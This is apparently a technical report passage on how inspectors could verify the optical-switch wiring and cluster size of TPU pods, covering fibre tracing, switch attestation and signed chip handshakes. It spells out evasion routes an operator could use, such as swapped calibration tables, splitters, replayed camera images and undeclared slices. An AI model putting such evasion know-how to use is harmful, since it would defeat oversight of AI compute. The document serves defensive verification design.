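Jouppi and Swing list 6,144 "fiber strands" for a pod, or one per link, which doesn't match the 12,288 that two per link would make. They may be counting each two-fibre cable as one strand. An inspector could settle this by looking at a single switch, and should do so early, because a switch with one fibre per link would have room for a second pod's links.

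The two-fibre wiring also affects which connections the switch can make. Google's software joins only "out" links to "in" links, and Liu and colleagues give each link 64 possible partners. However, if every link has a position on both sides, the mirrors could apparently join any two of the 128 links, including two "out" links. The papers don't cover the transceiver and routing details that determine whether the chips would accept such a connection. A cautious verifier would treat these connections as possible until the operator showed otherwise.

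### The inspection, in order

1. Count the switches and the ports on each. A TPU v4 pod should have 48 switches, each with 128 duplex ports in use and eight spare.
2. Trace each fibre from its port to a position on a cube face.
3. Account for every spare port.
4. Look for fibres that leave the room.
5. Seal or photograph the plugs, panels and switch cases.
6. Return at random times and check a sample again.

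Counting the ports on the front panel could miss a fibre attached inside the case. Each mirror chip has 40 mirrors beyond the 136 in use, and to make sure that nobody had attached a fibre to one of them, an inspector would have to open a few switches chosen at random. This would be a mild version of destructive testing of hardware samples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing scale by Brundage and colleagues that puts such testing at its highest level, which they consider not yet feasible as a whole.

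Tracing is easiest when a fibre runs unbroken from end to end. Urata and colleagues report that Google's datacentre network uses such fibres, without patch panels (boards of sockets where technicians can re-plug cables), because each extra connector loses light. But the runs can be several hundred metres long and share overhead trays with many other fibres. The pods may be wired differently from the datacentre network, since Makhija shows optical patch panels in the Ironwood rack, along with pre-installed fibre bundles and coils of spare fibre. In an Ironwood hall, the inspector would have to look behind the panels and also list the coiled fibres, since a technician could plug them in later. At an assumed rate of one minute per link, tracing a TPU v4 pod would take about 100 hours, or just over three working days for a team of four. At the cube end, the team could also record the chips' unique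 identifiers, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes to use for counting chips.

Each switch has eight spare ports. A cube needs two ports on each switch, so the spares could attach four more cubes, or 256 chips. The operator could also use them to connect the pod to a neighbouring one. The 48 switches have 384 spare ports in total, and a full pod arranged as a 16×16×16 torus has 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 links between its two halves. If all the spares were wired to the neighbouring pod, the connection would therefore have three-quarters of the capacity between the halves of one pod. Real performance would probably be worse, because the result would not be the regular torus that Google's routing is designed for. Permanently blocking the spares isn't practical, because Google uses them for link testing and repairs. A reasonable compromise is to seal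 them and require the operator to log each seal it breaks and each fibre it moves.

Some fibres leave the room legitimately. Every rack has uplinks to the datacentre network, and Jouppi and Swing report that Google trained its PaLM language model for 56 days on two pods that communicated over it. The inspector therefore has to distinguish the uplinks from the ICI fibres and check that the uplinks end at packet switches. A verifier who taps a cluster's declared connections has a similar problem, because data could still escape through others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests addressing this with physical inspections, cameras, barriers and sensors. For a pod, a barrier could be a wall with a single opening for cables, where an inspector can count every fibre.

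Later visits can be shorter because the inspector can check a random sample of links. If someone has moved 1% of the 6,144 links, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If someone has moved only one link, the chance of finding it is about 5%. Sampling therefore works for checking a limit on cluster size, because an operator would have to move many links to enlarge a cluster usefully. Like random snapshots, it is a poor test of separation, because a single link could break it. To verify separation, the inspector would have to check every link or rely on the seals.

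### How many topologies remain

The wiring rules out most connections. A pod's 6,144 optical links could in principle form about 18.9 million pairs. Under Google's published rule, each of the 48 switches allows 64 × 64 pairs, for a total of 196,608, or about 1% of the possible pairs.

Identifying one of a switch's 64! full settings takes at least log₂(64!) ≈ 296 bits. A plain list that gives the partner of each "out" link as a six-bit number from 0 to 63 takes 384 bits per switch, or 18,432 bits (about 2.3 kB) for all 48. A short email could therefore hold any one of the pod's roughly 10⁴²⁷⁷ topologies. If the switches can also join two "out" links or two "in" links, the minimum rises from 296 bits per switch to about 356.

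In this set, an "out" link may join the "in" link with the same dimension and position on any cube, including its own, and no link may be used twice. That rule and a 6,144-row table listing each link's port define the whole bound. A verifier can test any reported port map against it in a fraction of a second.

### Identifying a fibre

The bound is only as reliable as the table, so the verifier needs to know that the fibre in a given port is the one the table lists. Operators identify fibres in several ways, but mostly to catch mistakes, and a dishonest operator could easily evade some of these checks.

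Labels are the cheapest method. Google labels every link and also records the cabling in a database that its scheduling software uses as the authoritative record. This database would be a natural starting point for the operator's declaration. But a label doesn't prove a fibre's identity, because a technician can move it to another fibre.

Link tests check whether a cable works and leads to the expected place. Urata and colleagues describe a "cable audit", run after each expansion of the datacentre network, that sends packets over the link. A second test then measures the link's error rate. Zu and colleagues report that software on each host in the pods continuously compares the cable connections with the database. This should catch an accidental swap, but the check will still pass if the operator swaps two fibres and edits the database to match.

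Some patch panels keep their own records. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021) is an international standard for them, and CommScope's *Automated infrastructure management* quotes its definition of a system that detects "the insertion or removal of cords". The detection may not involve the data path. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *The value of intelligent physical-layer management* describes a product in which a ninth wire in the patch cord carries connection information from panel to panel. Such a system can log that a cord is in place while someone reroutes the cable behind the panel. It also can't track fibres that run directly from rack to switch.

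Reflectometry examines the glass itself. An instrument sends laser light into the fibre and records the faint light that returns. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light backwards (Rayleigh backscatter), in a pattern that differs for every fibre and that nobody knows how to copy. *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions* (Nadimi Goki, Civelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this pattern as a fingerprint for fibres and whole paths through a network. *An Optical-Fiber-Based Key for Remote Authentication of Users and Optical Fiber Lines* (2023) applies the idea to checking fibre lines remotely.

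Palomar's spare ports might make such readings fairly convenient. A reflectometer in a spare north position could examine any idle fibre on the south side, and one in a spare south position could examine those on the north side. This suggestion is based on how the switch works and would need testing. The switch would have to pass the instrument's wavelength, and the readings would have to fit between jobs. The fingerprint also identifies only the fibre, not the machine at its far end, so it would stay the same if someone unplugged the fibre from one cube and plugged it into another.

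The table compares how these methods would cope with three changes: a swapped fibre, a splitter that sends part of the light elsewhere, and a second optical switch hidden along the route. Its entries are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Swapped fibre | Splitter | Second switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | missed if the labels move too | missed | missed |
| Link tests | found, unless the operator edits the database | missed if it takes little light | missed while it connects the expected ends |
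| Patch-panel records | found only at a monitored panel | missed | missed |
| Reflectometry | found at the switch end, missed at the cube end | found if it takes much light | probably found, as extra connectors along the route |
| Tracing by hand | found | found if visible | found if visible |

Splitters are hard to find when they take little light. Diverting half the light causes a loss of 3 decibels, which a test should detect, but diverting 1% causes a loss of about 0.04 decibels, which could look like ordinary variation between connectors. A third chip probably couldn't join a job through a splitter, because an ICI link starts only after a handshake between its two ends, but a receiver might still copy the data. Splitters therefore threaten separation claims much more than limits on size.

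### Does the bound make every pod one large cluster?

A standard TPU v4 pod always counts as a cluster of 4,096 chips when judged by its wiring, so the bound is the same whether the pod runs only small jobs or trains the largest models. An operator that runs only small jobs could fairly object to this, but it can tighten the bound by removing or moving fibres.

The simplest way to limit the size of a cluster is to unplug cubes from the optical switches. Jobs smaller than a cube need no optical links, so the operator could unplug the cubes it reserves for them. With 16 cubes unplugged, the largest possible cluster falls to 3,072 chips.

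A more thorough way is to recable the pod. Sixteen cubes have 16 × 96 = 1,536 optical links, which would exactly fill the regular ports of 12 switches. On paper, the operator could divide the 64 cubes into four groups of 16 and give each group 12 of the 48 switches. No switch would serve two groups, so no setting of the mirrors could produce a cluster larger than 1,024 chips. Each switch would still have 64 "out" and 64 "in" links, and therefore 64! settings. The number of possible topologies would not change even though the largest cluster would be a quarter of the size, so that number is a poor guide to what an operator can build.

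This would make the cluster less flexible. Slices of 2,048 chips or more, which made up 8% of the sample from November 2022, would no longer fit, and the scheduler would have to find all the cubes for a job within one group. A failed switch would also break four times as many links on each cube in its group. However, the operator might face fewer questions about its workloads. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes security hardware for AI chips, suggests that users who can prove their devices form only small clusters, with limited bandwidth to the outside, might not have to verify in detail what they run. Locking the switches' settings could impose a similar limit without moving any fibres.

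### Chained and shared switches

The bound assumes that every fibre from a switch ends at a chip. If one ends at another optical switch, the chip at the near end could connect to anything the second switch can reach. Suppose one link runs between a switch in pod A and the matching switch in pod B. Any of the 64 "out" links on A's switch could then join any of the 64 "in" links on B's. That adds 4,096 possible connections, as many as A's switch had on its own, although only one of them can exist at a time. For chained switches, the inventory should include the number of links between switches as well as the chips they could connect.

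If each switch in a chain loses 2 decibels, about 40% of the light gets through two switches and 25% through three, before any other losses. In 2022, Urata and colleagues named chained switches as a future use that lower losses would help make possible. They also planned to extend optical switching between buildings on a campus. Current losses make long chains unlikely for now, but they don't rule out a chain of two.

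Sharing a switch between pods loosens the bound further, because no limited set of links separates the pods. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google was developing a 300×300 switch. Two TPU v4 pods would need 256 duplex ports on each switch, so 48 switches of this size could serve both. The largest possible cluster would then double to 8,192 chips.

When a fibre leads to a switch in another building, the inspector also has to list that switch's fibres and follow any that lead to further switches. The trace is complete only when every fibre ends at a chip or a sealed plug. If the operator won't open the other building, the verifier has to assume that any chip there could join the cluster, up to the capacity of the connecting fibres. The operator can avoid this by unplugging those fibres where they enter the inspected room.

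## What an optical switch can and cannot testify to

A verifier needs evidence from the switches, or from the chips at either end of a link, to find out which of the possible links exist at a given moment. An optical switch may not be able to supply any.

A component can serve as a witness if it meets three conditions:

- It observes the fact in question.
- It can sign a statement of that fact.
- The operator cannot easily make it produce a false statement.

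The light path fails the first two, because lenses and mirrors cannot measure anything or hold a key. A packet switch can identify its neighbours by exchanging messages with them. Anazawa, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of an SDN Controller for Open Optical-circuit-switched Networks*, point out that an OCS cannot run such discovery protocols, so network operators have to enter which machine is on which port. Any machine names attached to a port map therefore come from the operator.

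However, a controller, which is an ordinary computer, aims the mirrors. It can measure where they point, and with a suitable key it could sign the result. Any attestation from an OCS would have to come from its controller. The third condition is the difficult one, because the operator owns this computer. In Google's case, the operator also designed it and wrote its software.

### How Palomar's controller sets and watches a path

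Urata and colleagues describe Palomar as having two halves. The front half contains the fibres and mirrors, and the rear half contains the processor board, power supplies, fans and the boards that supply high voltages to the mirrors. The processor runs Linux, with the same base software as Google's packet switches. Google replaced the packet-switching parts with image processing and with code that tracks the mirrors' positions and the health of the cameras.

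A new connection goes through four steps:

1. The processor receives a command, such as "join north 5 to south 92", and passes it to a programmable chip that controls the driver boards.
2. The driver boards apply the voltages that the factory stored for this pairing. Each mirror needs two, so a connection needs four.
3. A lamp module shines light with a wavelength of 850 nanometres on each array of mirrors, and a camera records the reflections. The tilt of a mirror determines where its spot appears in the image.
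4. The control software compares each spot with its best position and adjusts the voltages until the two match.

The data travels at wavelengths of around 1,300 nanometres, and filters inside the switch separate it from the 850-nanometre light. The controller can therefore confirm that a path exists whether or not any chip is using it. The two cameras also provide a consistency check, because each one images only one of the two mirrors on a path. For light to pass from north 5 to south 92, the first mirror must point at the second and the second must point back at the first.

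Older designs needed a detector for every mirror. Google uses one camera per array because this made the switch cheaper and easier to manufacture. It would also help with attestation, since the 48 switches of a TPU v4 pod contain 96 cameras, whereas one detector per fibre position would mean 13,056 detectors.

### What the controller could sign

Nobody seems to have published a design for an OCS that signs its own state. Judging from the hardware, a controller could sign three kinds of evidence: the requested port map, the measured mirror positions, and, in switches with the right sensors, the optical power at each port.

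The commanded port map is the weakest evidence, because it is only a copy of the instructions. Anazawa and colleagues built software that controls switches from several manufacturers. After each command, it reads back the connections that the switch lists as active and raises an error if they differ from the request. Anazawa and colleagues warn that a switch with a hidden fault may list a connection as normal without having made the path. Only the machines at the two ends can detect this, because they lose their signal. Since a fault can produce a false reading, an operator could presumably produce one on purpose.

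Mirror positions are better evidence because they are measurements. They show that a path exists even when no data flows. They also cover the whole switch, since light can only cross it via two mirrors. If the signed record covers every mirror and none points from group A's ports to group B's, the switch has no path between those groups. The record would take about 1.1 kB, with two coordinates for each of 272 spots and two bytes per coordinate.

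A picture of the switch's mirrors doesn't show whether the fibre behind a port is broken, which machine is at the far end, or what, if anything, that machine is sending.

Optical power shows that light is really arriving. CALIENT (2015), a manual for the manufacturer's 320-port and 160-port switches, lists readings for the power entering and leaving each port, along with the loss across each connection:

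loss = power in − power out (all in decibels)

A plausible loss suggests that light is crossing the switch between the declared ports. It doesn't show where the light came from, since any suitable laser would produce the same reading as a working chip. Power readings can also miss a swap. If the switch is supposed to join port 5 to port 92 and port 6 to port 93, but instead joins 5 to 93 and 6 to 92, all four ports still have light. The power levels would reveal the swap only if the two signals differed noticeably in strength.

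The sensors are not very accurate either. HUBER+SUHNER, which makes the Polatis switches, specifies an accuracy of plus or minus 1 decibel for its optional power monitors. Subtracting one reading from another could give an error of up to 2 decibels, more than the switch's typical loss of 1 decibel. A splitter that diverted a fifth of the light would reduce the power by about 1 decibel, so it could go unnoticed in a single reading, though a sudden change would be easier to spot.

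The strongest evidence also depends on the claim. An operator would want power readings to show that a link was in use, but mirror positions to show that two groups had no connection, because a port with no light may still be connected to another. Polatis switches can make and hold connections with no light on the fibre, so an operator could set up a path and leave it unused until the verifier had finished reading the sensors.

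Palomar has no power sensor for each port. Anazawa and colleagues consider switches with such sensors impractical inside datacentres because they lose extra light, and the transceivers there have little to spare. By HUBER+SUHNER's figures, one monitor raises the maximum loss from 2.0 to 2.5 decibels, and that extra half decibel is about 11% of the light. Google worked to bring Palomar's typical loss below 2 decibels in total, so an operator would probably resist adding half a decibel to satisfy a verifier.

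### What commercial switches offer

The table shows which features manufacturers' documents describe for four product lines. An empty cell means only that the document doesn't describe the feature.

| Switch | How it steers light | State it can report | Software and access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIENT S320 and S160 | tilting mirrors | connections and their status, power at each port, loss per connection, software versions | user accounts, alerts for logins and failed logins |
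| Polatis 6000n | piezoelectric | optical power on each connection (optional), power alarms | central login systems |
| Molex High-Radix | tilting mirrors | | SONiC-based, recalibrates its mirrors automatically |
| Lumentum R300 | tilting mirrors | connections, through a standard management interface | SONiC-based |

The CALIENT manual is eleven years old, but it shows how much an OCS can report. CALIENT's switches can send alerts when someone adds, deletes, activates or deactivates a connection, and when the system restarts. HUBER+SUHNER's *Advancing software controlled optical circuit switching* also lists audit logs for the Polatis range. These alerts and logs would be useful to a verifier if it could trust their source.

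None of the documents for the CALIENT, Polatis and Molex switches mentions attestation or a signed port map. That doesn't rule out such a feature in switches from Lumentum, Coherent or Telescent, or in a private arrangement with a large customer. Molex's *High-Radix Optical Circuit Switch (OCS) Platform* says the company tailors the product to each customer, so a buyer could at least ask for the feature.

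The security features that the documents do list do not prevent the operator from forging readings. Central logins control who may change a connection. CALIENT's switches support version 3 of the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which can authenticate readings on their way to the operator's management software using a secret key that the switch and the software share. This stops outsiders on the network from forging readings, but the operator also has the key and can use it to forge any reading. Attestation needs a private key that the operator cannot extract from the switch.

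Shared software may make it easier to add an attestation feature to optical switches. SONiC is an open-source operating system for network equipment. Lumentum (2026) lists a SONiC-based operating system for the R300, and Molex also uses SONiC, so manufacturers could in principle develop the feature once and use it in several products.

Standards for optical circuit switches are at an early stage. Converge Digest's *OCP Launches Optical Circuit Switching Subproject* names iPronics and Lumentum as leaders of the Open Compute Project's group and lists Google, Microsoft, Coherent and Polatis among its members. The group aims to develop open products that work together but does not appear to have published a specification for telemetry or security. At the International Telecommunication Union, China Telecom, Huawei and ZTE were still proposing a first technical report on these switches in September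 2025 (ITU, *Proposal to initiate a technical report on optical circuit switch (OCS)*, 2025).

The closest thing to a common format is a data model that Anazawa and colleagues wrote for their own controller. It lists the connections the user requested separately from those the switch reports as active, and it has fields for optical power. It worked with robotic, mirror and piezoelectric switches from four vendors, so one format for signed statements could probably cover all three technologies. But their software translates each vendor's commands outside the switch. A signature added there would prove only what the translation software had received, so the signing key would have to be inside the switch.

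### Altered firmware

The simplest way to falsify a signed port map is to change the software that produces it. Modified firmware could measure the mirrors correctly, discard the result and sign whatever the operator wanted.

The usual remedy is measured start-up, which records the software a device loads before that software has a chance to interfere. In the common design, a security chip contains a register, r, that starts at a fixed value. Before each program c runs, the program already running computes c's fingerprint with a hash function H and adds it to the register:

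r ← H(r, H(c))

Software cannot set the register directly, and only a restart clears it, so its final value, r, depends on which programs loaded and in what order. When the verifier sends a nonce, the chip signs it together with r, and the verifier compares r with the value that approved firmware should produce. The chip can also block use of the port-map key unless r matches that value, which ties each signed map to approved software.

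Datacentre equipment already uses the necessary parts. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes a model in which every device has a trusted component that checks the firmware at start-up, protects it during updates and restores it if it becomes corrupted. The project has also published general papers on secure boot and attestation. Applying these methods to an OCS looks like ordinary engineering, though nobody appears to have tested the combination. The measurement would have to include the programmable chip that controls the driver boards, because altering that chip could send a mirror to the wrong place while the main processor still ran approved software.

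Google is a harder case because the manufacturer, which would normally vouch for the switch, also operates it. A valid signature would prove that the switch was running software Google had approved, and a verifier checking on Google would learn little from that. The verifier would need to review the source code, confirm that it produces the installed firmware, and have some control over how the keys get into the switches. Having the manufacturer vouch for the switch works better if a customer runs the pod on its own premises, because Google is then vouching for switches that somebody else operates.

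Measured start-up also covers only the software that loaded, so an operator who exploited a bug in running firmware could change its behaviour without affecting r. Restarting the switch just before a check would help, but every switch in a TPU v4 pod links to all 64 cubes, so it may always be in use. If a restart released the mirrors, it would break every running job with a link through that switch.

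### A false calibration table

Approved firmware can still sign a false statement if the data it relies on is false. Palomar depends on its calibration table, the list of mirror voltages for its 18,496 pairings. Each switch has its own table, because the factory tests up to 30,976 combinations of mirrors to find the best ones.

Suppose the operator swaps the entries for south 92 and south 93. When told to join north 5 to south 92, the controller tilts the mirrors to send the light to 93 instead. If the operator has also swapped the expected positions of the spots, the camera images still match the table, and the controller signs a map that wrongly shows 5 joined to 92. This has the same effect as swapping two fibres outside the switch, but nobody has to touch a fibre or break a seal, and the operator can reverse it remotely in seconds.

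If all 48 switches swap the same two cubes in this way, the declared topology still has the right shape and slice sizes, so a limit on slice size would still hold. But a separation claim could fail, because a cube the operator declared isolated might be working with another customer's slice.

There are three possible remedies, all untested for this purpose:

- The start-up measurement could include the table. This is cheap, but it gets complicated if the switch recalibrates itself, as Molex's does, because the fingerprint then changes for legitimate reasons.
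- The verifier could keep a copy of each table and accept only small corrections. A table contains 18,496 × 4 = 73,984 voltages, or about 148 kB at two bytes each, so all 48 would fit in roughly 7 MB. Redirecting a beam to a different mirror should require a much larger change than correcting for drift.
- The verifier could test the switch with its own light before the operator installs it. Each setting tests 136 pairings at once, so 136 settings cover the whole table.

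The third test is the most convincing because it doesn't rely on the factory's honesty. It would take a little over two minutes, assuming one second per setting, but it needs a light source on every input and a way to tell the inputs apart. The verifier would then have to seal the case. The factory chooses which mirrors to connect to the front panel, so a technician who opened the case could swap two internal plugs and make a correct table wrong.

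### Swapped fibres and replaced switches

Nothing inside the switch can detect that someone has swapped two fibres outside it. The remedies are to inspect the fibres and to identify the machines at each end of a link.

A replaced switch is easier to guard against, but only if the key belongs to the part that holds the mirrors. Every circuit board in the rear half of Palomar is designed to be replaced in the field, so a key on the processor board identifies only that board, not the mirrors in front of it. A dishonest operator could move the board to another room, feed it recorded camera images and have it sign false maps while an undeclared board aimed the real mirrors. Lumentum's R300 also separates its passive optics from its controller and drive electronics, so the same concern could apply there.

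Seals on the boards and the case would help. Each camera could also have its own key and sign every image together with the verifier's nonce. The operator would then have to fake the camera's optical input, which is much harder than replaying a file. This would require 96 trusted cameras per pod, and nobody seems to have built one for this purpose.

The calibration table might also serve as a fingerprint of the mirrors. Voltages stored for one set of mirrors should aim another set poorly, so the cameras would have to make unusually large corrections after each command. A verifier who could see those corrections might notice that someone had moved the board. This idea is untested, and altered firmware could conceal the corrections.

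TPU v4's existing wiring allows a further check. When two cubes are neighbours along one dimension, all 16 switches for that dimension make the same connection between them, one for each position on the cube's face. The port maps of those 16 switches should therefore be identical in normal operation, and a single false map would disagree with the other 15. This check would catch a single replaced switch or a faulty table, but not an operator who altered all 16 in the same way.

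### Sensors that the verifier owns

All of these remedies still require some trust in the operator's equipment. To rely on it less, a verifier could install its own sensors on the fibres next to the switch.

HUBER+SUHNER's *Optical circuit switching for network monitoring and cybersecurity* describes a passive tap, which diverts a small share of the light to a monitoring system and lets the rest continue. A tap that takes 1% of the light barely weakens the signal, apart from losses in the tap's connectors. From a 1-milliwatt signal, it would collect 10 microwatts, which an ordinary light detector can measure easily. The detector could be made too slow to read any data, which should make it more acceptable to the operator's customers.

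Such a sensor would mainly show when connections changed. Moving a mirror interrupts the light on the far side of the switch for some milliseconds. If the signed port map showed no change all afternoon but the verifier's sensor recorded a gap at 14:03, the operator would have to explain it. A restarting transceiver also causes a gap, but the sensor on the incoming fibre would record that one too. (Where light travels both ways in one fibre, the tap would need a separate detector for each direction.)

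The sensor wouldn't show which port the light had moved to. To find out, the verifier could add a faint marker light to the incoming fibre, at a wavelength the data doesn't use, and look for it on the outgoing side. Palomar's mirrors reflect a wide range of wavelengths, so the marker should follow the same path as the data, and it would work even when the chips weren't sending data. It would prove the connection without help from the controller. The difficulties are the light lost in the extra filters and the number of fibres. Nobody appears to have tested the method in an AI cluster.

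Sensors on three switches, one in each dimension, would cover every regular slice of a TPU v4 pod, because the 16 switches in each dimension normally make the same connections. This would mean monitoring 768 fibre positions instead of all 12,288 used for regular links. An operator could try to hide a connection by making it only on the other 45 switches, but the resulting slice would lack some of its links and might run more slowly or not at all. Moving the sensors between switches at random times would make such evasion harder to plan.

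### Switches without mirrors

The evidence a switch can provide depends on how it steers light. Polatis switches use piezoelectric actuators, which move slightly when a voltage is applied. These switches can hold a connection without light, so their controllers presumably get the actuators' positions from something other than the data signal. A signed record of those positions would serve the same purpose as Palomar's camera images, but a verifier would have only readings from inside the switch to examine, not a picture.

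Silicon-photonic switches guide light through channels on a chip and have no moving parts. Those available in 2022 had too few ports for a TPU pod, though iPronics, which develops such switches, now helps lead the Open Compute Project's group. Their settings are voltages or temperatures at many small junctions, and a controller could sign those settings or readings from light sensors on the chip. Some junctions can divide light between two outputs. A port map that lists only pairs could leave out the second output, so the signed statement would have to include how much light goes to each.

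Robotic patch panels, such as Telescent's, are the easiest to check. The robot moves plugs, so an inspector can trace a connection by eye without trusting the controller. Because the plugs stay in place without power, a verifier could also have the operator restart the controller and measure its firmware without interrupting jobs, which may not be possible with a mirror switch. But these panels are slow. If each connection took five minutes, a robot making one at a time would need 40 minutes to make the eight connections that an 8×8×8 slice requires on each switch.

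## Linking light paths to identified chips

A signed port map can show that a switch has joined port 5 to port 92, but identifying the chips behind those ports relies on a cabling table that may be wrong or out of date. Unlike the switch, the chips read the data that arrives, so they can identify themselves to each other over the link. TPUs already do something similar whenever a job starts, though only to catch faults.

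### How TPU v4 finds its neighbours

According to Zu and colleagues, the set-up library libtpunet works out the topology with a breadth-first search. The search lists a starting chip's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until no new chips appear. In an 8×8×8 torus, it should find six chips one hop away and 18 chips two hops away, and finish after 12 hops with 512 chips and 1,536 links. A different result means that a link has failed or leads to the wrong place, and libtpunet can route around some of these faults.

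Healthd, the host software that compares the cabling with Google's database, checks all 24 links of the host's four chips. If it detects a serious fault, it signals the scheduler to move the job.

These checks should catch most accidents, but they are not attestation, because the operator controls both the software and the database. Zu and colleagues do not describe any signatures on the results, so an outsider could not tell a genuine topology from an invented one. The identifiers are also unsuitable. Libtpunet numbers each chip for routing, but only for the duration of the job, so the same chip may have a different number in the next job. The links have permanent identifiers, but these describe a position on a cube, not the device that occupies it.

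### A signed version

There seems to be no published protocol for signing ICI neighbour discovery. The outline below is an inference that combines TPU v4's existing start-up sequence with ordinary attestation methods. Suppose that the operator has declared a link between chip A and chip B:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, N, to every chip through the host computers.
2. Chip A picks a random number, a, and sends it over the link with its own identity and the number of the link it is using. Chip B does the same with its own random number, b.
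3. Each chip signs the nonce, both random numbers, both identities and both link numbers, and sends the signature over the link.
4. Each chip checks the signature it receives and sends the verifier a signed report of the exchange.
5. The verifier matches the two reports, looks up both links in the cabling table and checks that the switch's port map joins the corresponding ports.

If A used its link i and B used its link j, the core of A's report would be:

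Sign_A(N, a, b, A.i, B.j)

The nonce shows that the report is recent. Including both identities stops a dishonest device from reusing A's signature in an exchange with a third chip, and the link numbers tie the report to particular ports on the switch.

The exchange of signed messages has to stay on one link because TPU chips forward packets for each other. An ordinary message from A could pass through three other chips and still reach B, making two distant chips look like neighbours. In TPU v4, a layer below routing manages each link separately. It already performs a hardware handshake to confirm that both ends are ready to start the link, so it would be the natural place for the signed messages. Adding them would require new firmware and perhaps new hardware.

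The amount of work is modest. Each cross-connection joins two of a full pod's 6,144 optical links:

6,144 ÷ 2 = 3,072 optical connections, with two reports each, or 6,144 signed reports.

If each report is 500 bytes, the reports total about 3 MB. The chips can sign in parallel, and none has more than three optical links. Each link requires a chip to sign twice, once for the exchange and once for the report, so if a signature took 10 milliseconds, a chip with three links would spend 60 milliseconds signing. Collecting the reports would probably take longer than producing them.

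These reports would not identify every chip. Eight of the 64 chips in a cube are in its interior and have no optical links, so 512 chips in a pod would sign no reports. To include them, the verifier would also have to check the copper cables and circuit-board traces inside the racks. That adds 9,216 links, for a total of 12,288 links and 24,576 reports. The internal wiring doesn't change between jobs, so the verifier would only need to check it at the first inspection and after repairs.

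The same method would scale to Ironwood. By Makhija's count of optical links, its 144 racks would produce 13,824 reports on 6,912 connections if every link were in use.

### Whether TPUs have the necessary keys

The scheme requires each chip, or at least each machine, to have a private key that nobody can copy. Google's papers on TPU v4 describe no such key, but its later publications suggest that newer TPUs have most of what is needed.

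Google's description of its Titanium security hardware, last updated in September 2024, lists TPUs among the chips that can use Caliptra, an open-source security block built into the chip. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and signs the result with a unique key that the hardware protects. Titanium also includes Titan, a separate security chip on the motherboard that, according to Google, gives the whole machine a strong identity. A Caliptra key would identify one TPU, while a Titan key would identify a machine that may contain several. A machine's identity is probably enough for claims about cubes, because a TPU v4 cube consists of the same 16 machines unless someone replaces one.

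For Ironwood, Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy list an integrated root of trust (the protected part of a chip on which its other security checks depend), secure start-up, and support for Component Measurement and Authentication. The last lets a chip prove its identity and firmware to its host over PCIe, the connection between them. An Ironwood chip therefore seems able to identify itself to its host, but their presentation describes no equivalent feature for neighbouring chips to identify themselves to each other over the ICI.

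Google also has a working system for checking machines. Its *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, recommends two levels of keys. The manufacturer certifies a permanent device key, which then certifies a key specific to the current firmware. A signature from the second key therefore identifies both the hardware and the software it was running. Before giving a machine any work, Google's scheduler sends a nonce and compares the signed answers with a policy that lists the expected parts and firmware.

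A topology scheme could reuse much of this, but each policy describes only one machine. It records where each part sits inside that machine, not what is at the far end of its cables. Google writes a new policy when a machine's intended hardware or software changes. Optical connections change with every job, so they would need a separate statement.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) gives the most detailed account of attestation on TPUs. It describes a service that runs Gemini models on private data from users' phones. Google extended Titanium to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Servers in this service check each other's attested identity before opening an encrypted connection, much like the handshake described above. However, they appear to communicate over the datacentre network, where messages may pass through several packet switches. The check therefore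 shows that two genuine servers can reach each other, but not that a particular fibre joins them. Google calls this attestation "internal-facing" and planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence in a later release.

In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reported on the security firm NCC Group's 100-person-day review of the service for Google. They found that servers trust each other because Borg Prime, the central part of Google's scheduler, vouches for them. This design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not if Google as a whole misuses the system. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the company that designs the chips could always build in a way to extract data. They assessed privacy, but the same reasoning applies to topology, and a verifier checking on Google can't assume that the company as a whole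 is honest.

An inspector could reduce this dependence by recording every chip's public key while taking the inventory. Storing a 32-byte fingerprint of each key would take about 131 kB for 4,096 chips. The verifier would accept only the recorded keys, so Google could no longer invent chips by issuing new keys. But if Google had kept a copy of a chip's private key from the factory, another device could still use it to impersonate that chip.

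Customers had less access to TPU attestation than Google's own services did. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) described new attested products from Google Cloud that covered CPUs and Nvidia GPUs but not TPUs. One of these products lets a customer have Intel check the evidence instead of Google, which is a useful precedent for independent verification. The TPU 8tx, announced later, should bring attestation to TPU customers, but Google doesn't appear to have published a way for TPUs to sign messages to their ICI neighbours.

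Nvidia is further ahead. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a unique key fused into each Nvidia GPU, with a chain of certificates leading back to the company. Nvidia also documents a tool that attests the GPUs and the NVSwitches (the packet switches that connect them), then checks that they are connected in the expected configuration. This is the closest existing precedent for attested topology, but it is an easier case because the switches can produce evidence about themselves and the tool has a known configuration to check against. In a TPU pod, the expected topology changes from job to job.

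Chips without keys are harder to include. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying GPUs by small differences in memory timing, without special hardware or a manufacturer's key. A similar method might work for older TPUs, but it seems untested. The operator's software could also interfere with the measurement.

New hardware would give stronger evidence but take years. In *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose security devices that can authenticate each other, so that several can jointly support a claim about one large workload. They estimate that adding such hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. New firmware would be faster, but it would rely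 on the protection the chips already have. For signed handshakes, this favours Ironwood and later generations over TPU v4.

### Existence and completeness

Two matching reports are good evidence that a connection exists. They say nothing about connections whose chips send no reports.

Suppose an operator declares 56 of a pod's 64 cubes and says the other eight are switched off, but has secretly joined those eight into a slice of 512 chips. Every declared chip answers correctly, and the verifier receives 5,376 valid reports on 2,688 connections. The reports are all true, but none of them covers the secret slice.

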